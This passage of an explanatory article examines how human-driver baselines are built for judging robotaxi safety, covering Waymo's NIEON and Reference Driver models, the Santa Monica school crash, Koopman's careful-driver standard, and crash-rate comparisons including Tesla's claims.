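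surprise = −log(probability that the observer gave to what happened)

With natural logarithms, an event the driver thought 50% likely has a surprise of 0.7, and one the driver thought 1% likely has a surprise of 4.6. The same event can surprise one driver more than another. A driver who has noticed a car creeping forward thinks it more likely to pull out, and so is less surprised when it does. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues at Waymo used a machine-learning model to predict where other cars would go, then measured how far the cars' actual movements departed from the predictions. They demonstrated this measure and some alternatives on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that braked abruptly during a turn.

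The version of NIEON that Waymo has tested against its own cars relies on human judgment instead. For each type of conflict, Waymo defines what the driver expects at first (such as the car ahead continuing to move) and what is actually happening (it is braking hard). Annotators follow written rules to mark when the evidence of the change begins and ends. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of human drivers, converts the time between those two points into a response time. NIEON then brakes, or brakes and swerves, about as hard as people do in real near-crashes. It reaches its maximum braking of 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds.

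### Sixteen fatal conflicts

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's system in reconstructions of fatal crashes. The study began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who would use the results, reconstructed the 91 crashes with enough information. The researchers then excluded vehicles that Waymo's minivan could not stand in for and roads that it did not serve, which left 72 crashes.

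In 16 simulations, the Waymo car had to brake hard or swerve because another road user had done something unexpected. (The researchers set aside cases in which a vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.) The results were:

| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, out of 16 | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The injury figures compare the simulations with the original crashes. In the simulations, 7% of the original injury risk remained with Waymo's system and 16% with NIEON, the modelled human, so the remaining risk was more than twice as high with NIEON.

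Sixteen conflicts from one city are a small sample, and the difference in crashes prevented is only two cases. If the two drivers were equally good, Waymo's system would do better in both of those cases by chance one time in four. The injury results are more consistent. NIEON crashed in six conflicts, and Waymo's system had a lower injury risk in all six. All the authors worked at Waymo, and the simulations ran on the company's own platform. Waymo first released the study in 2022 with the same figures, so the results probably describe its software from that time.

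The study compares the two drivers on *collision avoidance* (escaping a dangerous situation once in it) but not on *conflict avoidance* (not getting into one). NIEON starts each conflict with the Waymo car's position and speed. This improves the modelled human's results if a real driver would have been speeding, but worsens them if a real driver would have read the scene earlier and slowed down, as with the child who lets go of a parent's hand.

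Scanlon and colleagues state that this "always-attentive driver" does not exist in the human population. NIEON's response in any one conflict is meant to be ordinary for a sober person watching the road, but no person is sober and watching the road every time. NIEON is therefore a higher baseline than the average driver, who is sometimes distracted or impaired. It is a lower baseline than the best possible human driver, because it uses a single estimated response time for each conflict and some attentive people will respond faster.

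### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced a successor to NIEON called the Reference Driver, or ReD, developed with researchers at TU Delft in the Netherlands. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would respond. ReD also selects an action and can revise it as the situation develops. It is the model in Schumann and colleagues' paper in *Nature Communications*.

The model repeats a cycle every 0.2 seconds. It starts by inferring the other vehicle's distance and speed from the size and looming of its image, with a looming threshold of 0.00215 radians per second. At that threshold, the looming of a 1.8 m wide car closing at 20 m/s becomes detectable at about 130 m. The laboratory experiments showed that a fixed threshold is an approximation.

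Next, the model generates 75 possible futures for the other vehicle. It favors those in which the other driver follows rules such as staying in lane or giving way, until that driver breaks a rule.

The model then compares its current plan with the best outcome it could hope for. The shortfall counts as surprise, and surprise accumulates:

new total = old total + rate × current surprise

While the total is below 1, the model extends its current plan. When the total reaches 1, the model makes a new plan for the next six seconds by trying out a limited number of combinations of braking, accelerating and steering. It weighs the risk of a collision against leaving the lane, losing speed and harsh maneuvers. If the new plan moves from the accelerator to the brake, the model waits 0.2 seconds, because a driver's foot can't be on both pedals at once.

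In one simulation, the model is following another car at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds behind, when that car brakes hard. The model takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise for a new plan, and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, so its own car starts to slow after 1.4 seconds.

### How well it matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two and left them unchanged for the third.

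In the first, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The model's response times grew with the distance between the cars, in close agreement with a meta-analysis of earlier human studies. Like people, it braked harder when the situation was more urgent.

In the second, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. The human data came from a simulator study at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 people in each of three versions. When the other car crossed at a steep angle or only partly entered the lane, most people steered around it. When it headed more directly at them, most crashed. The model behaved similarly, crashing in 82% of its runs of that last version. Its timing was less accurate when the car only partly entered the lane, and it typically steered at least half a second later than people did in that version.

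The third was the Canadian intersection study, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. Each of its two versions had 26 participants, and the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. In the version where the other car never stopped, the model crashed slightly less often than people did. About a tenth of those people crashed without any visible response, perhaps because they were distracted, which the model never is. The model's response times also varied less than people's because it represents one driver with fixed settings.

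The researchers then removed the model's parts one at a time to see which ones mattered:

| Part removed | Car ahead brakes | Oncoming car crosses over | Car turns without giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looming threshold | Brakes too early when the gap is long | Little change | Little change |
| Accumulation of surprise | Responds far too fast | Responds too fast, and often stops in the other car's path | Responds too fast, and avoids crashes that people have |
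| Uncertainty about the other car | Responds slightly later | Avoids every crash | Avoids every crash |
| Expectation that others obey the rules | Responds slightly later | Crashes less in one version, more in another | Avoids nearly every crash |
| Pedal change | Brakes 0.2 s sooner | Brakes 0.2 s sooner | Brakes 0.2 s sooner |

Removing the looming threshold made the timing inaccurate only when the driver was following a braking car and had to notice that the gap was closing. In the other two situations, the important movement is sideways, so looming is nearly irrelevant. A good fit in one situation therefore does not show that a model has the right components for the others.

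Several of the changes made the model drive better in these tests but less like people. A reference driver has to reproduce human limits, including some human crashes, or the baseline is too high. Its settings also affect the baseline. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the hardest version of the oncoming-car test fell from 82% to 52%. An automated car that crashed in 65% of those runs would therefore be rated better than a human under the original setting but worse under the new one.

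### When the developer builds the yardstick

Waymo uses the Reference Driver to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes, so it has a stake in how well the modelled human drives. The researchers set thirteen of the model's parameters by hand. The most influential were the rate at which surprise accumulates and the penalty for a collision. Human data limit these choices but do not determine all of them. Raising or lowering the number of plans the model considers worsened its fit to human crash outcomes, but not by a statistically significant amount. None of this suggests that Waymo chose its settings to flatter its cars, but a developer could unintentionally make many defensible choices that all bias the comparison in the same direction.

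Waymo replies that the work is open to scrutiny. Both the Reference Driver paper and the 16-conflict study have been peer reviewed, and three of the Reference Driver paper's seven authors are at Delft. The research code is licensed for non-commercial use, including benchmarking for research publications. This is a substantial answer, because anyone who doubts a setting can change it and rerun the tests. The intersection result is also hard to explain as tuning, since the researchers had fixed the settings beforehand.

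The released code covers the modelled human but not the Waymo car, so outsiders can check only one side of a comparison between them. The research version of the model may also differ from Waymo's own, which Waymo describes as fully automated and free of hand-coded rules, because the research version has the relevant traffic rules written in separately for each situation. Waymo calls its model a "careful and competent" driver, but the paper tests it against participants in general, not a group chosen for careful driving. The human data is not entirely independent either, since Johan Engström of Waymo co-wrote both the Leeds simulator study and the Reference Driver paper.

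The alternatives have similar problems. The background to the first model in Regulation 157 comes from Japan's car manufacturers' association, and the regulation gives no source for the numbers. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026) consider such rule-based models too simple and propose learning a reference driver from drone footage of human traffic. They have recorded more than 7.5 million trajectories but have not yet built the model. Ordinary traffic also contains few emergencies to learn from. When Schumann and colleagues tried an existing machine-learned model on the oncoming-car test, it matched people poorly, they suspect partly because of this shortage.

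In a stronger check, an outside group would choose new conflicts, record how attentive people respond, and run the developer's model with its settings already fixed. The intersection test did part of this, with 26 people in each version and one other car.

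## The Santa Monica crash: attentive driver or careful driver

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo argued that its car had done better than an attentive human would have. Critics argued that a careful human would have been driving more slowly before she appeared. Both arguments could be right, because they use different human baselines.

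### What happened

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the fullest official account. At about 8:30 a.m. the Waymo car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around its front and hurried across the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb.

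Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model is presumably NIEON, since the crash came months before Waymo announced the Reference Driver. The difference in speed matters a good deal to a pedestrian, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph.

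The NTSB places the Suburban in the queue for the stop sign, although early accounts had the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo's own crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also describes vehicles stopped in the opposite lane. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. That is possible, but the car had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been gaining speed. A gentle acceleration of about 1 m/s² would have taken it from 15 mph at the end of the zone to 17 mph before it braked.

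Neither federal investigation has produced a published finding that settles the argument. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its investigation on 28 January. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (9 November 2026) covers a new, separate probe into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. It mentions the January investigation but reports no outcome. The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September and gave no probable cause.

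NHTSA also asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and choose a speed in them. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers, which the company or the agency appears to have redacted.

### How much the approach speed matters

Waymo's statement doesn't give the response time or braking rate behind the 14 mph figure, but a rough calculation shows what the comparison includes. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash. Assume that both drivers brake at a constant 7 m/s², and that the girl appears when the car is at the same point on the road. The distance a car needs to slow down is

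distance = (starting speed² − final speed²) ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m. The Waymo car therefore began braking 2.3 m before the modelled human would have. At 17 mph, or 7.6 m/s, a car covers 2.3 m in 0.3 seconds. On these assumptions, braking 0.3 seconds earlier accounts for the whole difference between 14 and 6 mph.

Now suppose the modelled human had approached at a different speed. The distance available is however far the car travels at 17 mph during the driver's response time, plus the 1.3 m of braking. That is 5.1 m if the response time is half a second and 8.9 m if it is one second. With the same response time and the same distance, the modelled human would do as follows:

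| Approach speed | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 25 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits at 10 mph | Hits at 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 0.4 m short | Stops 1.5 m short |
| 10 mph | Stops 1.5 m short | Stops 3.0 m short |

The result at 10 mph barely depends on the response time. Stopping from 10 mph takes 1.4 m, only 0.1 m more than the modelled human's braking distance in the original comparison, and the car travels a much shorter distance before the brakes go on. The driver stops short with any response time above about 0.03 seconds, and nobody can react nearly that fast.

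The Waymo car needed an even smaller reduction in speed. With the same reactions, it would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 2 mph slower. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, which is 15² = 225 for stopping from 15 mph and 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph. Stopping from 15 mph therefore takes less road at any given braking rate.

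Real brakes take time to build up force, and Waymo's figures are approximate. A slower car would also have been somewhere else when she ran out. She came from the car's left and its right front corner hit her, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her without stopping.

Waymo's attentive driver starts at the same speed as the Waymo car, 17 mph, so the comparison measures only collision avoidance and cannot show that 17 mph was too fast. If the Waymo car had approached at 25 mph, the modelled human would also have started at 25 mph and hit the girl at that speed. The Waymo car, braking 0.3 seconds sooner, would have hit her at 21 to 23 mph, and Waymo could still have reported that its car did better than an attentive human.

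A careful driver chooses a speed before any child appears. With that driver as the baseline, the test includes approach speed and so also measures conflict avoidance.

### Koopman's case for the careful driver

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, made this objection within about a week of the crash. *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (Koopman, 2026) argues that companies call a crash unavoidable when they mean that nobody could have avoided it once the danger was in plain view. In Koopman's view, the right comparison is with a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to apparent risks, such as a child running out between cars at school drop-off. Koopman accepts that models like NIEON are useful, but they don't assess whether the car should have been more cautious before the child became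 visible.

The argument also applies away from schools. Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, hit a parked car's door as the driver opened it. Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. Koopman replies that a careful driver who sees someone finish parking on a busy shopping street expects the door to open, and slows down or moves over.

Among human drivers, too, faster reactions don't necessarily mean safer driving. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman points out that young drivers have faster reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. The dashcam experiment described earlier also found that younger drivers detect hazards faster. If safety depended mostly on quick detection, younger drivers should crash less.

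Koopman describes the alternative as a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit until a collision is imminent. That description doesn't fit this crash well, because the car was going 8 mph below the limit. Koopman wrote before the NTSB published that detail, and acknowledges not knowing whether the car had adapted to its surroundings. The car may have been going slowly because of the children, or only because it had just turned a corner. Waymo's answers to NHTSA could show which.

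A less flattering human baseline is how people often drive. Billy Riggs, who directs a program on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, uses it to defend Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, pointing out that its cars keep to the speed limit and many people in school zones do not. The 25 mph row of the table supports Riggs, because even a driver at the legal limit would have hit the girl before braking. But NHTSA is asking whether the Waymo car used appropriate caution, and a comparison with how people often drive doesn't answer that.

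### Objections to the careful-driver standard

Koopman's standard is harder to apply than Waymo's. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), from Changing Lanes, a newsletter that supports driving automation, is sympathetic to Koopman's standard but takes the objections seriously. It compares the standard to what people expect of professional drivers, such as bus drivers.

Before a crash, the standard is vague enough that two good bus drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without anyone thinking either is at fault. A court can reconstruct the scene afterward and decide what the driver should have expected, but an engineer has to tell the car how to behave beforehand. "Slow down near schools" is good advice, but the engineer has to give the car a specific speed or a way to calculate one. In Santa Monica some guidance was available, since the school's location and drop-off time were public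 and the limit on the adjoining stretch was 15 mph. It is less clear what speed a careful driver would have chosen 40 feet farther on. In the calculation above, 15 mph is slow enough for a driver with the Waymo car's reactions but too fast for the modelled human.

A related worry is that hindsight makes every crash look like proof that the car should have been more careful, so no automated car could ever be cleared. Changing Lanes rejects this objection here because the crossing guard, the stopped cars and the children were all visible before the girl ran out. The NTSB also reported that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, which strengthens that reply. It was reasonable to expect that a child might run into the road.

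The table uses 10 mph because that speed would have prevented this crash, so the choice relies on hindsight. Researchers could set a fairer baseline by showing experienced drivers the video up to the moment before the girl appeared and asking how fast they would be going. They could also measure how fast people drive on that street at drop-off time and use a low percentile of those speeds. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

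Changing Lanes is more concerned with what happens after investigations. If companies must explain their car's speed after every serious crash, the explanations may become expectations, then unofficial rules, then grounds for liability. Companies might respond by keeping their cars away from busy places. Koopman might welcome that during school drop-off, having suggested to Axios that a careful driver might take another route altogether. Slowing down would also have caused little inconvenience, since driving 100 m at 10 mph instead of 17 mph takes about nine seconds longer and the car was empty. The inconvenience would be much greater if cars had to crawl past every parked vehicle that could hide a child, because most city streets have such vehicles.

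Another complaint is that human drivers don't have to produce a record of everything they saw and why they acted as they did. Changing Lanes gives this little weight, arguing that investigators would demand such a record from people if they could get one. But it says regulators should demand the record only when inspecting an incident afterward. For example, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact and an explanation of the system's decisions.

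Changing Lanes treats delay as the hardest objection to dismiss. If automated cars are safer than the average driver, holding them back until they match a careful driver leaves more driving to people who may be drunk, distracted or exhausted. But the same argument would justify any system that beat the average, however it behaved around children. It also has little force in this case, because Koopman wants more caution near schools at certain times, and Waymo could make that change while its cars continued to operate. Delay would be a stronger objection to a rule that required a company to prove careful driving in every setting before it could start operating.

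Changing Lanes proposes clear rules for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as school zones during operating hours and active construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would commit beforehand not to treat every bad outcome as a fault. In the Santa Monica crash, much would depend on the rule's boundaries, since the 15 mph zone had already ended.

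Waymo's and Koopman's comparisons are both about a single crash. In a reply to a reader, Koopman accepts that judging robotaxis incident by incident may not be the best way to minimize total harm, but he expects the public to insist on it.

### What the law asks for

UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane keeping systems to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Despite the name, its two models of a "competent and careful" driver mainly test collision avoidance, because they take the automated car's speed as given. A separate clause requires the system to adapt its speed to the road and the weather. The regulation was written for highways, so little of it applies to a street outside a school, although UN regulators have also drafted rules for automated driving in general.

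The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is broader. It requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, which officials must use to judge whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The principles must aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not specify how slowly such a driver would pass a school, so the people who write and apply the principles have to decide.

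Neither law governs a crash in California. The state's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent given the weather, visibility and traffic, even below the posted limit. Being under 25 mph therefore didn't by itself make 17 mph acceptable. The approach speed has long been part of the legal test, at least for human drivers.

The second aim of the UK Act's safety principles is that roads in Great Britain should be safer with automated vehicles than without them. The baseline for this aim is existing traffic, including drivers who are neither careful nor competent.

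## The average driver in crash statistics

To compare automated cars with existing traffic, researchers need to know how often people crash. They calculate a rate from public records:

crash rate = crashed vehicles ÷ millions of miles driven

The reference population is everyone who drove in that place and period, however well or badly. The summary statistic is a mean weighted by distance, so someone who drives 30,000 miles a year counts ten times as much as someone who drives 3,000.

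The human crash rate should count crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That works out to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so, as Waymo points out, its rate should be compared with the 3.3. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would be 24% below that rate, but would look 32% worse than human drivers if it were compared with the 1.9.

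### Matching the roads

Crash rates vary widely from place to place. On freeways alone, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore builds its human baseline from police and mileage records for the areas where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles.

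Crash rates also vary within a city. Chen and colleagues at Waymo developed an adjustment that weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. A robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a baseline of 5. If it crashes 4 times per million miles, its rate is a third higher than the city average but 20% lower than that of people driving the same mix of areas.

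An unmatched comparison can also make the machine look safer than it is. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined one manufacturer's claim that its more automated cars crashed 43% less often than its less automated ones. Adjusting for each group's share of freeway driving reduced the difference to 10%.

Time of day is harder to match, because the mileage records are annual averages. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that 41% of the Waymo crashes they studied happened in the dark, against 27% of human crashes. Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, which would make the baseline too strict, or they may perform relatively worse in the dark. People outside the company can't tell which explanation is right without mileage by hour.

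### Crashes that never reach the police

People often don't report crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. Automated-car companies, by contrast, had to report almost any contact until the federal rules changed in June 2025. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

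Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) show how much the choice of baseline matters. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. On those figures, Waymo's crash rate was 83% higher.

The researchers then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" for 25 of the 372 and "maybe" for 39. Counting all 64 gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The interval accounts for chance but not for the researchers' subjective judgment. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 203 of the crashes were reportable, more than three times as many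 as the researchers counted.

Early comparisons of automated cars with human drivers disagreed wildly. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a 2018 paper that used 42 California crash reports to conclude that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than people. California required companies to report property damage of any amount, so those reports included minor incidents. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd screened out minor incidents and found that Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, crashed 64% less often than people.

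Researchers can also correct the human crash rate for unreported crashes. If police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 estimates the true rate, which is 47% higher. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes but not for serious injuries or airbag deployments, where it has no good estimate of how many go unreported.

### Waymo's latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers in the same areas:

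| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate and treat the human rate as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The count of three could rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in the last category until it obtains the police report.

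Errors in the human baseline are probably a bigger concern than chance. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The choice of area matters more in San Francisco, where Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27, or about 1.9 with the same correction. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources agree closely once both include the correction. The San Francisco rates probably differ because Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues still found 76% fewer injury crashes for Waymo in San Francisco, even with the lower baseline and their own screening of minor crashes.

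Empty cars also lower the injury figures. A human-driven car always carries at least one person, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag comparison shows the same 82% reduction, so empty seats cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage.

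Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's driverless cars have fewer of them per mile than human drivers. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about five per 220 million miles. City Journal counts two for Waymo's driverless cars over 220 million miles, neither of which killed anyone in the Waymo. A fleet exactly as safe as the human average would have two or fewer about one time in seven. Koopman told *The New Republic* that Waymo needs a billion miles before its record on deaths is clear. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 22 fatal crashes. If Waymo had half as many, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

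*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) made a broader case for doubt in January. The claim in its title still holds for deaths, but it no longer holds for injury crashes, at least for Waymo in the cities studied, because the IIHS researchers reached a similar result by a different method. But they relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, since no other company published enough to calculate a rate.

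### Tesla's "U.S. average"

Tesla's best-known safety claim is about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that drives while the owner watches and stays ready to take over. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), the company reported in November 2025 one major collision per 5.1 million miles with the software on, against a U.S. average of one per 698,781 miles, which works out to 86% fewer collisions per mile.

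Tesla calculates the U.S. average by dividing total U.S. miles driven by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators object that Tesla counts its own major collisions by airbag deployments. In many crashes a vehicle is towed but no airbag deploys, so the U.S. average includes milder crashes than Tesla's own count. The senators add that federal data on airbag crashes was available.

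They also criticize comparing Teslas with the whole national fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features. Tesla attributes a crash to the software only if the software was on within the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver saw trouble coming and took control six seconds before impact, the crash would therefore not count against the software.

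Tesla acknowledges some of these limits and considers a comparison within its own fleet the most direct. This baseline is stronger and shows a smaller advantage. Tesla's *Article 39* documents, which support requests for regulatory exemptions, report 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the software in use, depending on the type of road, than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Owners still choose when to use the software and may drive themselves in difficult conditions. They also step in when it makes mistakes, so the result measures the driver and the software together.

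Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or once per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appear to crash about four times as often. But the robotaxi figure counts crashes reported under federal rules, while the human figure counts collisions as Tesla defines them. A similar mismatch made Waymo look 83% worse than human drivers. Fourteen crashes are cause for concern, but they are too few to support a precise ratio.

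### Taking out the drunk and distracted drivers

The average can also hide a difference between good and bad drivers. Suppose people crash 2.0 times per million miles and an automated car crashes 1.5 times. The car looks 25% better. Now suppose that impaired and distracted driving makes up 5% of human miles but 40% of human crashes. The rate for everyone else is

remaining rate = overall rate × (1 − share of crashes) ÷ (1 − share of miles)

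which is 2.0 × 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.26 crashes per million miles. The automated car, at 1.5, is 19% worse than sober, attentive drivers. It is far better than the impaired and distracted ones, who crash 16 times per million miles.

The reversal depends on the invented shares. If bad driving caused only 20% of the crashes, the remaining drivers would crash 1.68 times per million miles, and the car would still crash less often than they do. The car does worse than they do only when the share exceeds about 29%.

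The same formula gives a rough test of Waymo's lead in the IIHS study, where its crash rate was 32% of the human average. If impaired and distracted driving again made up 5% of miles, it would have to account for about 70% of human crashes for the remaining drivers to match Waymo. Excluding such driving from the baseline is therefore much less likely to erase Waymo's 68% lead than a 25% lead.

Nobody can properly calculate a crash rate for sober drivers, because police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. This is why Waymo uses its model of an attentive driver in simulations of individual conflicts and has no equivalent crash rate. Comparisons with newer cars are possible. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which examined insurance claims over 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers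 overall and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so the stronger baseline made little difference.

One argument for keeping bad drivers in the average is that they are on the road now. If automated cars replaced a representative share of all driving, the change in crashes would depend on the average crash rate of all drivers, including drunk ones. Teoh and colleagues distinguish the question of how crashes would change from the question of how well a human could drive, and consider both legitimate. Researchers can also calculate the overall rate quickly from public records, so they can update it as fleets grow.

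Beating the average driver may not be much of an achievement, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS result but calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". British law's standard of a careful and competent driver is higher. A practical objection is that robotaxi rides don't replace a representative sample of driving, since many passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or an Uber.

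### Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers

A baseline of ride-hail drivers would answer that objection, but the data is scarce. Flannagan and colleagues built one from recordings of these drivers at work, which can capture crashes that police never hear about. According to *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan's transportation research institute (UMTRI), the aim was to compare driving in similar environments. Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, describes a larger fleet that supplied more miles and a smaller one with more precise instruments. Many of the cars came from another General Motors subsidiary.

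*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early robotaxis in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, and Cruise had a significantly higher one. The data covered only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, so the study provides little evidence about current systems.

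A July 2026 report by the advocacy group Open Plans and a research program at Hunter College seemed to reverse the verdict on Waymo. It compared Waymo's national record with that of New York City's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, and found that Waymo had 1.5 times their rate of crashes causing death or serious injury (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). The researchers argued that professional drivers were the right baseline because they were 14 times safer than typical drivers.

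The result rested on three Waymo crashes and 16 by professional drivers, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The definitions were a worse problem. City Journal, in an opinion piece critical of the report, noted that 15 of the professionals' 16 serious crashes were fatal. For all vehicles in the city, there were about 13 serious crashes for each fatal one. The professionals' figures imply, implausibly, that taxi drivers regularly killed people but almost never seriously injured anyone without killing them.

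The count for professionals used a much narrower definition of serious injury, closer to "life-threatening". If professionals had the same ratio as everyone else, they would have had about 190 serious crashes, and Waymo's rate would have been about an eighth of theirs. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions.

For injury crashes of any severity, the same report had found Waymo's rate to be 67% lower than the professionals'. That figure is based on far more crashes, but it still compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early record encouraging but still recommends that companies be required to compare their cars with professional drivers before they can get a license. That requirement is reasonable if the city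 collects data on both sets of crashes under the same definitions.

### How safe people want the cars to be

Passengers may also use their own driving as a baseline. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the others in their group. Among the Americans, 88% placed themselves in the safer half, as did 77% of the Swedes. The study was small and limited to students, but it illustrates why "safer than the average driver" may not persuade people, since most of them think they already are.

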